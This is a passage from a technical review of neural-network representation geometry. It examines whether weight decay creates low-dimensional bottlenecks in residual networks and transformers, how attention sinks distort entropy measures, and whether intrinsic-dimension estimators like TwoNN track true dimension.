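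Sun and colleagues' experiments also make it harder to link the valley to the bottleneck theory, in which weight decay favours few dimensions. When they trained the standard model without weight decay, its largest activation was 12,275, compared with 3,818 with it. If the other tokens' lengths changed less, the valley would be deeper without weight decay.

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, found that effective rank was higher after the gate than before it in a gated model with about 1 billion parameters. The gate weakened the directions most closely aligned with attention sinks more than those least aligned. The most aligned kept 74% of their covariance, compared with 94.5% for the least aligned.

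These results suggest that sinks could make ordinary tokens more alike, because when many tokens attend to the same one, their attention outputs share a component. But Kim and colleagues measured the output of attention, with each coordinate rescaled, rather than the full vectors that pass from layer to layer. The shared component may be small in those full vectors, since heads copy little from the first token.

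Other models would allow a direct test. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in a gated model, activations grow gradually with depth and no layer has a significant sink. Kim and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, a large working model, uses this design. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 without normalisation layers, in which the first token's vector has a moderate length at every layer. In ordinary GPT-2 models, that vector is nearly ten times as long as those of the other tokens.

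Wu and colleagues came closer to such a test by building transformers with narrow middle layers. In their 2-billion-parameter version, the narrowest layer is three quarters of the way through and has about 30% of the base width. Coordinates that a narrow layer does not use pass around it unchanged. The model predicted text slightly better than an ordinary transformer of the same size, with a loss of 2.726 versus 2.751.

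The standard model's entropy fell to nearly zero in the middle layers, while the narrow model's stayed higher. Wu and colleagues conclude that a narrow middle prevents the representations from collapsing. But a shorter first-token vector in the narrow model would produce the same difference in entropy, so the result does not establish that the standard model's other tokens had collapsed.

### What would settle the question

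The most direct test is to remove the first token and any others with massive activations from the matrix, then recompute the entropy at every layer, without changing the model. Subtracting the mean of the remaining vectors would remove their shared direction, and rescaling them to equal length would prevent another long vector from dominating. If the entropy still dips and recovers, ordinary tokens compress too, but if it stays flat, the long vectors caused the dip.

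The answer is hard to work out from published entropies. If the first token is perpendicular to the others and has a share p of the total, the entropy of the other tokens is

(H + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)) / (1 − p).

In the example with 100 tokens, 1 − p is about 0.01, so dividing by it multiplies any error in H by about 100. An error of 0.01 nats in H would shift the result by about 1 nat.

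A second test is to train models on the same data with and without massive activations, as Sun and colleagues did, and compare their entropy. This would show whether the ordinary tokens compress only when a massive activation is present.

Both tests concern the tokens within one prompt, but the bottleneck theory is about how many dimensions a network needs across all its inputs. Testing the theory would require the same measurement on ordinary tokens from many prompts.

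## Do skip connections remove the bias?

The argument for low-dimensional bottlenecks depends on the fact that, in a plain network, copying each dimension through a layer adds to the penalty on the sum of squared weights. A residual network's skip connections copy its input without adding to this penalty. If all its blocks (the parts that compute the corrections) have weights of zero, a 1,000-dimensional representation passes through 100 layers unchanged and the blocks add nothing to the sum. Copying the same representation through 100 plain layers would add 100,000.

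Most large networks in use have skip connections, and Jacot and Kaiser's results for leaky networks do not answer this objection directly.

### A price at the two ends

Boix-Adsera raised this objection in 2025 and replied that a residual network's embedding and unembedding matrices have no skip connections, so every direction that passes through them adds to the penalty. The embedding matrix W_e turns the input into the first representation, and the unembedding matrix W_u turns the last representation into the output.

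For linear networks, this penalty has an exact formula. Suppose each block contains two matrices, like the small networks inside a transformer. The cost is

½‖W_e‖² + ½‖W_u‖² + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights in the blocks).

Here λ is the price of weights in the blocks relative to weights at the two ends, not the overall strength of weight decay.

Suppose the network has to scale one direction by a factor σ. If the two ends together scale it by β, the cheapest split gives each a factor of √β, which costs β in total. The blocks can also amplify the direction by e^α. With very many blocks, this costs λα. Since β · e^α must equal σ, the total cost is

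σe^(−α) + λα.

The best choice of α gives a cost of

- σ, if σ ≤ λ
- λ(1 + log(σ/λ)), if σ > λ.

The cost of a whole matrix is the sum of these costs over its singular values.

| λ | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | One direction with σ = 10 | Three directions with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.39 | 3.30 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.168 |

At λ = 10, the blocks are penalised too heavily to be used, and the total penalty is the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm. At λ = 0.01, the penalty for a direction with σ = 4 is only about 25% larger than for one with σ = 1, so the total depends mostly on the number of directions. It therefore favours a single strong direction over three weaker ones, as in a deep plain network.

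The cost approaches a pure count slowly as λ shrinks. Even with λ at one millionth, the cost of the direction with σ = 4 is 9% higher. Very weak directions also still add little to the cost. At λ = 0.01, a direction with σ = 0.001 adds only 0.001.

### Amplifying instead of copying

For nonlinear networks, Boix-Adsera proved a counterpart to Jacot's sandwich theorem. If the depth goes to infinity and λ then goes to zero, the cost divided by λ log(1/λ) ends up between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank. The upper limit comes from a network that works as follows:

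1. The embedding shrinks the input by a factor of √λ.
2. The first few blocks reduce it to k numbers, where k is the bottleneck rank.
3. The middle blocks amplify these numbers by 1/λ, which costs about kλ log(1/λ).
4. The last few blocks compute the output from the k numbers, and the unembedding shrinks it by √λ to the correct size.

The middle layers therefore use their weights to amplify the k numbers, not to copy them. This weakens the prediction about representations. Surplus directions can remain while the needed ones outgrow them, both in Jacot and Kaiser's networks without a leak and in Boix-Adsera's version with one matrix per block, where the factor is 100 if λ = 0.01. A count of nonzero singular values would still include the surplus directions, but they would hardly affect the matrix-based entropy.

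The theorem leaves the same gap between the two ranks as Jacot's. It does not cover nonlinear networks at a fixed λ, and it has no counterpart to Jacot's proof that most weight matrices have low rank.

The model also omits attention and normalisation. Normalisation matters because transformers rescale each vector before using it, so a network could shrink its embedding without having to amplify the signal later. The unembedding would still add to the penalty, but the formula would have to change.

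Jacot later proposed a different measure of complexity for residual networks in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (2025). The measure, R, is the sum of each weight's size multiplied by how strongly the output responds to that weight. A rough argument suggests that about R²/ε² connections are enough to reproduce the function with an error of ε. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, that is 10,000 connections. R reflects how much computation a function needs, not how many dimensions it passes through. Weight decay does not minimise R directly, so the proposal does not settle how weight decay affects dimension.

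### Is ordinary training in this regime?

Equal weight decay on every matrix corresponds to λ = 1, where the penalty lies between the nuclear norm and a count of directions. The size of the outputs determines which of the two it resembles more. Only the ratio σ/λ affects the relative penalties, so making the outputs 100 times larger has the same effect as lowering λ from 1 to 0.01. The outputs of a classifier trained on cross-entropy can grow in this way. A language model's outputs can grow less, because the next token is usually uncertain and overconfident predictions raise the loss.

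Extra depth has much less effect in a network with skip connections than in a plain one. For λ = 1 and σ = 100, Boix-Adsera's formula for finite depth gives a penalty of 6.5 with 12 blocks, 5.8 with 48 and 5.6 in the limit of infinite depth. In a plain linear network, half the sum of squared weights for the same direction rises from 12.9 with 12 layers to 29.1 with 48. If transformers follow the residual formula, making them deeper should barely strengthen the bias.

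The number of matrices per block also matters. With one matrix per block, the sum of squared weights needed to make a given change approaches zero as the change is spread over more blocks, but Súkeník and colleagues show that a fixed amount remains with two. For example, amplifying a number by e² with two matrices per block takes a sum of about 4.4 over ten blocks and 4.04 over 100.

For this reason, they argue, networks with two matrices per block and constant weight decay generally do not reach full neural collapse. If the representations are within a small distance ε of collapse, closing the gap lowers the training loss by order ε² but requires weights whose penalty is of order ε. In a test on handwritten digits, collapse in such a network hardly changed with depth. Finding the best solution for these networks is still an open problem.

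### Weight decay and rank in trained networks

Weight decay can lower the rank of weight matrices even in shallow networks. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori proved an upper limit on the typical stable rank (the square root of the sum of squared singular values, divided by the largest singular value). This limit tightens as weight decay gets stronger and depends only slightly on depth. In their experiments, networks with two hidden layers had lower stable ranks under stronger weight decay, even when they misclassified many examples.

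They also found low stable ranks in the language models Phi-2 and GPT-J, although their theory does not cover skip connections. These results are weak evidence for the bias because they did not vary the weight decay in these models. A matrix with a low stable rank can also still have many active directions. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1 has a stable rank of 3.3, but the 999 smaller values account for 91% of the sum of squared singular values.

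Learning a general rule can also lower rank. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) studies small transformers that fit their training examples early but may only start to get new examples right much later, which is known as grokking. The paper counts the directions that hold 99% of each matrix's squared singular values. In the models that grokked, the two matrices of the network that acts on each token averaged about 18 and 12 directions. One model with a weight decay of 1.0 fitted all its training examples but got only 8% of new ones right, and its matrices had 68 and 62. Two of the models that failed with a weight decay of 0.1 had 82 and 78, and 81 and 78. Among these failed models, stronger weight decay went with a modestly lower rank, but the models that generalised had a much lower rank than any of them. The two effects are hard to separate fully, since weight decay may also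 help a model to generalise.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that weight matrices have a lower effective rank in the middle layers than in other layers throughout training. This difference did not persist when the labels were random. The theory also places the bottleneck in the middle layers, but the paper measures the rank of weights, not representations.

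Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in large transformers, in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They trained OLMo-2 and Llama-2 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters at different strengths of weight decay. They then measured the rank of two products of attention matrices: the query-key product, which determines which tokens a head attends to, and the value-projection product, which determines what the head adds to the token vectors. Their measure of rank was the number of singular values needed to reach 95% of the sum of all the singular values.

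| Weight decay | Query-key product | Value-projection product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual default) | nearly full rank | nearly full rank |
| 1.0 | about half the rank | still close to full rank |

Kobayashi and colleagues, whom Han and colleagues cite, had argued that the rank of both products should fall, because weight decay on two matrices that are multiplied together acts like a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. Boix-Adsera's calculation for two-matrix blocks uses the same fact. But the rank of the product that writes to the token vectors, which bears more directly on their dimension, hardly changed. In the Llama-2 models, it stayed stable up to a weight decay of 1.0 and then collapsed, along with performance.

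The default weight decay of 0.1 may be too weak to have much effect in a short training run. For the OLMo-2 models trained on 30 billion tokens, the published settings imply about 14,300 steps. Over that many steps, weight decay alone would shrink each starting weight to about 73% of its original value at 0.1, and to about 4% at 1.0. Random starting weights could therefore keep the rank high at the default. They cannot be the whole explanation, because the fully trained OLMo-2-1B, which trained for much longer, is also nearly full rank.

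Strong weight decay may be realistic. In the shorter runs, the models predicted text best with a weight decay of 0.5 to 1.0, but in a run seven times as long, 0.1 worked best.

Even a clear fall in the rank of these matrices would not establish a bottleneck. In a residual network, a block with a low-rank output matrix can add only a few directions, but the skip connection still carries all the directions already present. Han and colleagues also tested the representations with linear probes, which identified a text's sentiment and topic more accurately in models with stronger weight decay. This shows that the information was easier to extract, but it doesn't show that the information occupied fewer dimensions.

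### Rank during training

In some plain networks, rank rises late in training, although it should fall if weight decay removes surplus dimensions. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot trained a six-layer fully connected network on handwritten digits from very small starting weights. After the network escaped the first saddle point, one singular value came to dominate in each layer, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second large singular value appeared towards the end of training.

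Their theorem guarantees only weak dominance at ordinary depths. The ratio between the first and second singular values grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the layer's depth, so the guaranteed ratio doubles between layer 10 and layer 160. The result also does not carry over directly to residual networks, because the skip connections still pass on every direction that the embedding supplies when the block weights are tiny.

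*Representations Have Trajectories* compares plain and residual networks more directly. The paper follows 4,084 small networks, most of them learning a linear map of known rank from 32 examples. In 44% of the plain networks, the representation in the narrowest layer had a rank of about one and stayed there, compared with 9% of the residual networks. In 64-layer networks, skip connections moved the average start of the collapse from about layer 4 to about layer 16.

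We can infer little about weight decay from this difference. In a larger set of runs with three random seeds, all 2,846 networks that stayed at rank one were already there after a single training step. Half of the networks in that set started with rank-one weights, but the collapse was also common with ordinary starting weights. The collapse reflects how signals pass through untrained layers. Fewer than 1% of the collapsed networks in the main set learned the task. Skip connections protected networks from this failure, but a trained network could still be biased towards fewer dimensions.

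### An experiment that would decide it

The missing experiment is to train transformers of the same width on the same data while varying both weight decay and depth, and to measure the linear dimension of the representations at every layer, using ordinary tokens from many prompts. Training has to last long enough for weight decay to remove the random starting weights. Han and colleagues have already trained models that could be used for part of the weight decay comparison, but their deeper Llama-2 models are also wider, so they do not isolate the effect of depth.

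If the argument from plain networks carries over, stronger weight decay should lower the dimension of the middle layers, and deeper networks should have a longer run of low-dimensional layers. Boix-Adsera's analysis suggests that stronger directions should stand out more as weight decay increases, and that adding blocks beyond about a dozen should make little further difference. In the linear case, the bias disappears without weight decay on the embedding and unembedding, so training some of the models this way would test this explanation. If the dimension stays the same at every strength of weight decay, any bottleneck in these models must have another cause, such as the data or early training.

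## Do the estimators measure dimension?

The peak in intrinsic dimension is the main evidence against an early drop to a bottleneck, and it comes from estimators that use only a few thousand points. Schulte and Rügamer argue that these estimators do not track the true dimension of a network's representations, even roughly. The true dimension can only stay level or fall from one layer to the next, yet the estimates rise. Their proof is correct, but it applies to vanishingly small distances, while every estimate depends on the much larger distances between the available points.

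### Why a layer cannot raise the true dimension

Let μ(B(x, r)) be the share of the data that lies within distance r of a point x. The pointwise dimension at x is the limit, as r goes to zero, of

log μ(B(x, r)) / log r.

On a flat sheet, the share of points within distance r of a given point shrinks like r² as r goes to 0, so the ratio of the share's logarithm to log r tends to 2. TwoNN, the maximum-likelihood estimator and Gride are all designed to estimate this limit.

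A Lipschitz map never moves two points more than K times as far apart as they were, for some fixed K. The proof that it cannot raise the dimension takes four steps:

1. The ball of radius ρ around x lands inside the ball of radius Kρ around the new point.
2. The new ball therefore holds at least as large a share of the data as the old one did.
3. Take logarithms and divide by log(Kρ), which is negative when ρ is small. The inequality reverses, so the new ratio is at most log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log K).
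4. As ρ goes to zero, log ρ goes to minus infinity and the fixed number log K stops mattering. The right-hand side becomes the old dimension.

A map that raises dimension must stretch some small distances by arbitrarily large factors, as a space-filling curve does when it maps a line segment onto a square.

Some parts of modern networks are not Lipschitz, but these exceptions matter little. Standard attention has no single K for all inputs, though it has one for any bounded set of inputs. Some networks use gates that send each input only to the few parts of the network that score highest for it, and the output jumps where the choice of parts changes. But such a gate divides the inputs into finitely many regions, and if the layer is Lipschitz within each region, it still cannot raise the dimension.

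The theorem also covers data that lie on several surfaces, such as one for each image class, because it applies to each surface separately. Yet estimates for single ImageNet categories rise in ResNet-34.

Researchers often treat high estimates as lower bounds but still use them to compare layers. The comparison would be reasonable if a layer with a higher true dimension always received a higher estimate, but Schulte and Rügamer's theorem rules this out for any network in which the estimates rise.

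### Clouds that the theorem does not cover

The argument is valid only if each layer's representation determines the next one. This is true in the measurements of image classifiers, where a point contains all the activations of a layer, but not when a point contains only one token's vector, because attention brings in information from the other tokens.

Many vision transformers, for example, add a class token, which starts as the same vector for every image and collects information from the image patches. At the input, the class tokens for all images are a single point, which has dimension zero. After the first attention layer they differ between images, so their true dimension can rise. Schulte and Rügamer measured this token in three vision transformers, so a rise in those estimates does not contradict their theorem.

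The last-token vectors of a language model are a similar case. Before the first attention layer, they carry information about the last word but not the rest of the prompt. The theorem bounds their dimension by that of the whole input sequence, not by that of the last-token vectors one layer earlier.

### Text has dimension zero

For text, Schulte and Rügamer go further and show that the representations in each layer have dimension zero. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different sequences of 20 tokens, so each layer can produce only finitely many representations of such sequences, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. The dimension is still zero if prompts can have any finite length, because the set of possible prompts is countable.

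The pointwise version follows from the definition. If a prompt has probability c, every ball around its representation, however small, contains at least a share c of the data, so the ratio log c / log r goes to zero as the radius r shrinks. Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this to images, because they regard pixels as a rounded record of a continuous scene.

This result gives no more reason to doubt the peak than to doubt the estimates at other layers. If the true dimension of text is zero at every layer, an estimate of 10 at the first layer is as wrong as one of 60 in the middle. The limit does not usefully describe these point clouds. Mabrok instead assumes that the hidden states lie on a smooth surface. A countable set of points can lie on such a surface but does not determine its dimension, since the same points could also lie on surfaces of other dimensions.

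### How far the estimates fall short

Even where a true dimension exists, the estimators underestimate it when it is high. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 random points from balls of known dimension and repeated this 20 times for each dimension. Both TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator fell further short as the dimension grew. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a space with more coordinates changed the estimates little.

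The shortfall comes from a lack of close neighbours. With N random points in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, the nearest neighbour of the centre is at a distance of about N^(−1/d). For 5,000 points, this gives:

| Dimension | Distance from the centre to its nearest neighbour |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.92 |

In 100 dimensions, the nearest neighbour is almost at the edge of the ball. Halving its distance would take 2^100 times as many points. Neighbourhoods this large reach past the edge of the cloud, so the number of points inside them grows more slowly with distance than the formula assumes. This makes the estimate too low.

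One remedy is to compare the data with simulated samples that have the same bias. The existing method DANCo simulates balls of every candidate dimension and picks the dimension whose neighbour distances and angles best match those in the data. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) tested DANCo on 24 artificial surfaces and reported an average error of 6.3%, compared with 11.1% for TwoNN and 18.8% for the maximum-likelihood estimator.

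DANCo is sensitive to the lengths of the vectors. When Huang and colleagues drew random 70-dimensional points and varied only their lengths, the estimate fell from 71.9 to 22.8. Short vectors are closer to the other points, so they fill those points' neighbourhoods and change the typical angles. A variant that ignores differences in the average angle returned 66.7.

On real images, the choice of method matters a great deal:

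| Images | TwoNN | DANCo | DANCo, ignoring the average angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7s | 12.2 | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 26.1 | 21.2 | 32.8 |
| Koalas (ImageNet) | 31.3 | 24.9 | 45.0 |
| Butterflies (ImageNet) | 36.1 | 28.1 | 58.8 |

Equalising the contrast of the koala pictures raised DANCo's estimate from 24.9 to 72.2. For handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues cite maximum-likelihood estimates of 13 to 14 and estimates of 66 to 152 from a newer method that uses diffusion models.

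The estimators agree more on the shape of the profile than on its height. In four trained image networks, Huang and colleagues found a rise and fall with TwoNN, with the maximum-likelihood estimator and with their own variant using only Gride's distance ratios. But at the layers where this variant peaked, also matching the average angle lowered the estimates by 100 to 214 dimensions. The height of a peak is therefore a poor number to compare with a predicted bottleneck rank.

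### What changes in the language models

Schulte and Rügamer also studied what drives the estimates. They passed 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and took the last token's vector at each layer. Gride's estimates rose in the early layers of all three models.

The distances between neighbours grew through the layers. In the early layers, the distances to the nearest neighbours and to the 32nd and 64th neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1. Suppose a point's first two neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, a ratio of 1.10. If that ratio is typical of the cloud, the estimated dimension is 1/log 1.10, or about 10. If both distances grow by 10, to 20 and 21, the ratio falls to 1.05 and the estimate doubles to about 20.

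Schulte and Rügamer checked several possible causes. The number of coordinates stays at 4,096 throughout these models, so it is not a cause. The average cosine similarity between prompts hardly changes with depth, at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. The vectors do get longer, in a pattern close to that of the neighbour distances.

Growth in vector length cannot fully explain the rising estimates. Doubling every vector doubles every distance but leaves their ratios unchanged. In image classifiers, the estimates rise even though the vectors tend to get shorter with depth. The distances have to grow unevenly, as they would if each prompt's vector gained a component unrelated to those of the other prompts. This fits Schulte and Rügamer's suggestion that the models add context from each prompt to its last token.

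Their most important finding is that the Gride estimates change across layers much as a measure of linear dimension does. They subtracted the average vector at each layer and computed the matrix-based entropy of what remained. Like the estimates, this entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Convolutional networks and vision transformers showed a similar match. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates reflect how widely the variance spreads over straight directions.

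If so, their criticism of the estimators does not help the bottleneck theory, because in these models the spread over straight directions increases where the theory predicts an early drop.

However, TwoNN and centred entropy are not interchangeable. Ansuini and colleagues built a random Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the last hidden layer of VGG-16. The cloud had the same variance in every direction as the layer's representations, and so the same centred entropy. But its TwoNN estimate was two orders of magnitude larger and kept growing as they added points. TwoNN therefore responds to curvature and clustering that covariance does not capture, even if the profiles of the two measures often have the same shape.

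### A strip that seems to gain a dimension

The theorem and the measurements are compatible because they apply at different distance scales. In the third step of the proof, the effect of log K vanishes only as ρ approaches zero. For two-dimensional data with K = 1,000 and ρ = 10^−6, the bound on the ratio is 4, twice the true dimension. The bound falls to 2.2 only when ρ is about 10^−30.

The strip from the discussion of image classifiers shows the same effect. It is 10,000 units long and 1 unit wide, and it holds 1,000 points. This time, a layer stretches the narrow side 10,000-fold, turning the strip into a square. The figures are approximate and exclude edge effects.

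| | Strip | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to nearest neighbour | 5 | 158 |
| Average distance to second neighbour | 10 | 237 |
| Median ratio | 2 | 1.41 |
| Estimated dimension | 1 | 2 |
| True dimension | 2 | 2 |

The layer is Lipschitz with K = 10,000, and the true dimension never changes. The neighbour distances grow while their ratio shrinks, as in the early layers of the language models.

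An estimator would need neighbours about 0.1 units apart to find the second dimension of the original strip, and that would take about a million points. The usual reliability check, which repeats the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets of the data, would not reveal the problem. Removing points only moves the neighbours further apart, so the estimate would stay at 1.

The estimate of 1 is accurate at distances of 5 units or more, where the strip behaves like a line. The bottleneck theory also needs a dimension that depends on scale, because Jacot and Kaiser's continuous networks shrink surplus directions without ever removing them completely. An estimate therefore needs a stated scale, and layers whose vectors differ in size need comparable scales.

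*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* shows that an estimated dimension can be informative even when it differs from the true one. Its artificial task, the random hierarchy model, builds each input from a class label through several levels of rules, and each rule offers several interchangeable versions of a feature. The inputs form a finite set, so their true dimension is zero. The paper estimates a dimension from how quickly the distance between neighbours shrinks as the sample grows. In d dimensions, this distance shrinks like P^(−1/d) for P points, so if it takes 16 times as many points to halve the distance, the estimated dimension is 4.

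The steady fall in this measured dimension is easy to interpret because successive layers also stop distinguishing between interchangeable features, first at the lowest level and then at higher ones. The paper attributes the lack of an initial rise to the data having no irrelevant stretched directions. This supports the strip explanation for images, though the result comes from a small network and a different estimator.

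### When all the neighbours are the same word

Scale can also change which differences an estimator measures. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) built clouds of 10,000 last-token vectors from Wikipedia passages that ended in a noun, and varied the number of distinct final nouns in each cloud from 1 to 10,000.

Vectors for the same word tend to cluster together. At scale k, Gride compares the distances to a point's k-th and (k/2)-th neighbours. Let m be the number of samples per word:

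- If k is less than m, both neighbours can be other uses of the same word. The estimate then describes how that word varies with context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime.
- If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours must be different words. The estimate then describes how words differ from one another, which is the global regime.

In between, the estimate mixes the two. For N samples, the change begins when the number of distinct words reaches N/k, which is about 78 for 10,000 samples and k = 128. The prediction held at six scales, in eight models and with the maximum-likelihood estimator.

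Whether an estimate is local or global can reverse a comparison. At k = 128, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in almost every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the noun sample contained over 2,600 words with fewer than four uses each on average, while the preposition sample contained about 43 words with over 200 uses each. The noun estimate was therefore global and the preposition estimate mostly local. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind with 400 uses per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

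The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so the sampling probably did not cause it. A second, sharper peak near the output appeared only in samples at the transition, and Osman and colleagues consider it an artefact. Same-word neighbours become less common in the last layers, so the estimate there shifts from one regime to the other.

Cheng and colleagues also found a second peak near the output. Ordinary text mixes very common last words with rare ones, so their clouds probably contained both regimes. The same cause could explain part of the second peak, but nobody has tested this on their data.

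### How a peak and a dip can occur in one model

The first token can explain why Llama 3 8B shows both a peak in intrinsic dimension and a dip in entropy over the tokens of a single prompt. The first token's long vector dominates the entropy, but TwoNN gives that token no more weight than any other. In a prompt of 1,024 tokens with an average log ratio of 0.05, changing one token's log ratio from 0.05 to zero would raise the estimated dimension only from 20 to 20.02.

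The other apparent conflict is between two measurements of entropy. Schulte and Rügamer found that the entropy of the last tokens of many prompts rises and then falls through the layers, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the entropy of the tokens within one prompt falls and then rises. Both can hold in one model, as the made-up example below shows. The last tokens spread evenly over 10, then 50, then 20 directions. Each prompt has 100 perpendicular tokens, all of length 1 except the first, whose length is 1, then 100, then 10.

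| Layers | Entropy of last tokens, many prompts (nats) | Entropy of all tokens, one prompt (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Middle | 3.91 | 0.10 |
| Late | 3.00 | 2.98 |

The long first token affects only the second column, because it is not in the last-token cloud.

Schulte and Rügamer subtracted the average vector, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used the raw matrix. Subtracting the average would not remove the dip, because the leading direction in the middle layers of the example holds about 99% of the total either way.

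But subtracting the average can matter a great deal for last tokens. If the vectors have equal length and an average cosine similarity of 0.8, as in Pythia, one direction holds at least 80% of the raw total. The raw entropy would then be at most about 2.2 nats, while the maximum for 4,096 coordinates is 8.3.

The clouds' dimensions might also change in opposite directions without a long first token. As a model processes a prompt, its tokens take on a shared context, which could make them more alike while making different prompts easier to tell apart. Schulte and Rügamer point out that Viswanathan and colleagues found rising cosine similarity between tokens of the same prompt in Llama. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so the long first token cannot cause that rise by outweighing the others. But the rise could come from a single direction that the tokens share rather than from a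 general loss of dimensions.

### A comparison on the same checkpoints

The published profiles differ in their models, texts, clouds and measures all at once. A decisive comparison would use the same saved models and texts, and compute every measure on every cloud at each layer. The measures should include TwoNN, Gride at several scales, PCA counts, the participation ratio and entropy with and without the average vector. Each cloud should have the same number of points, for example the 1,000 tokens of one prompt and the last tokens of 1,000 prompts.

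The test proposed earlier for entropy, which leaves the first token out of the one-prompt cloud, should cover the other measures too. If the entropy dip disappears and the TwoNN curve hardly changes, one long vector explains the conflict in Llama 3 8B. Applying the same measures to untrained models, and to Gaussian clouds with matching covariance, would separate the effects of training and curvature from those of linear spread.

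The comparison also needs a cloud in which each point concatenates all the token vectors of one prompt, which language-model studies have mostly left out. A prompt of 20 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each would become a point with 81,920 coordinates. Each layer's cloud would then determine the next, as both the Lipschitz theorem and the bottleneck theory assume. Last-token clouds are a less fair test of the theory, because their early rise in dimension could simply come from context reaching the last token. If the linear dimension of whole prompts also rises in the early layers and stays high through the middle, the peak would be much stronger evidence against a bottleneck.

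## Do the middle layers change little?

Jacot and Kaiser's energy argument links two claims about the middle layers of a deep network, that their representations have few dimensions and that these representations change slowly from layer to layer. Either claim could be true without the other. A five-dimensional representation could turn in a new direction at every layer, and a residual network could pass many dimensions forward almost unchanged. Slow change in the middle layers is therefore not by itself evidence of a bottleneck.

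### Measures of change

The relative distance between two layers is the length of the difference between an input's vectors at those layers, divided by the length of the first vector. Cosine similarity compares only the vectors' directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole clouds of points. Let H and H′ hold the representations of the same inputs at two layers, after subtracting each layer's average. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use the form

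CKA(H, H′) = ‖H′ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖H′ᵀH′‖),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA is 1 if one cloud is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. A layer that only rotates its input therefore counts as no change, even if every point moves a long way.

Another approach is to remove a layer and see how much the output changes or its accuracy drops. This measures how much the network depends on the layer, which may have little to do with how far the layer moves the representation.

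Skip connections complicate the first three measures, because the vector usually grows as each layer adds to it. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to everything added before, and these additions vary across inputs to the same degree but independently. Every step has the same length, but the later ones look smaller:

| Layers so far | Length of vector | Relative distance to next layer | Angle to next layer | CKA with next layer |
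|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 45° | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 27° | 0.80 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 14° | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 6° | 0.99 |

Something similar happens in language models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that at the start of training, all layers add vectors of about the same length, because normalisation rescales their inputs. Later layers could learn larger weights to match the growing sum of these vectors, but weight decay discourages this. Weight decay may therefore make later layers change the representation less, for a reason unrelated to dimension.

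Gahtan and colleagues compared 16 language models with a reference case in which the updates are perpendicular. Their index is the inverse of the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. They call it "effective depth", but it is unrelated to the leakage strength of the same name. For L layers with perpendicular updates, the index is 2L/(L + 1), which is 1.94 for 32 layers and never reaches 2. The index can therefore be low even when every layer adds something new.

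Fifteen of the 16 models fell 20% to 44% below the reference, largely because their layers' updates resemble one another. Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding that most of the models' depth is unused.

### Even progress in classifiers

A network can also be judged by its progress on the task. In *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* (He and Su, 2022), the measure of progress is how well each layer separates the classes. Let S_w be the covariance of the representations around their class averages, and S_b the covariance of the class averages around the overall average. The separation fuzziness is

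D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries and ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. With two classes, D is the variance within classes along the line joining the two averages, divided by the variance between the averages. Lower values mean better separation.

He and Su found that each layer multiplies D by about the same factor ρ, so after l layers

D_l ≈ ρ^l · D_0.

Log D falls linearly with the layer number. In a 20-layer fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, each layer multiplied D by an average factor ρ of 0.818, halving it about every three and a half layers. Across nine such networks, with 4, 8 or 20 layers and three training methods, the correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.

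The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-10 and in two convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-13. In ResNets and DenseNets, it appeared when He and Su counted each block of several layers as one step. It required long training and batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples. In the 20-layer network, it began to appear after 100 passes through the data. Before that, the first layers made faster progress than the later ones.

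*The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves a result for linear networks similar to that of Wang and colleagues.

A network can have a tunnel even if D falls by the same factor at every layer. If D starts at 16 and halves at each layer, the first layer lowers it by 8 and the fourth by only 1. A linear probe could reach its final accuracy early while D keeps halving. The law also doesn't determine how fast the representation changes from layer to layer, since rotating the whole cloud of points leaves D unchanged.

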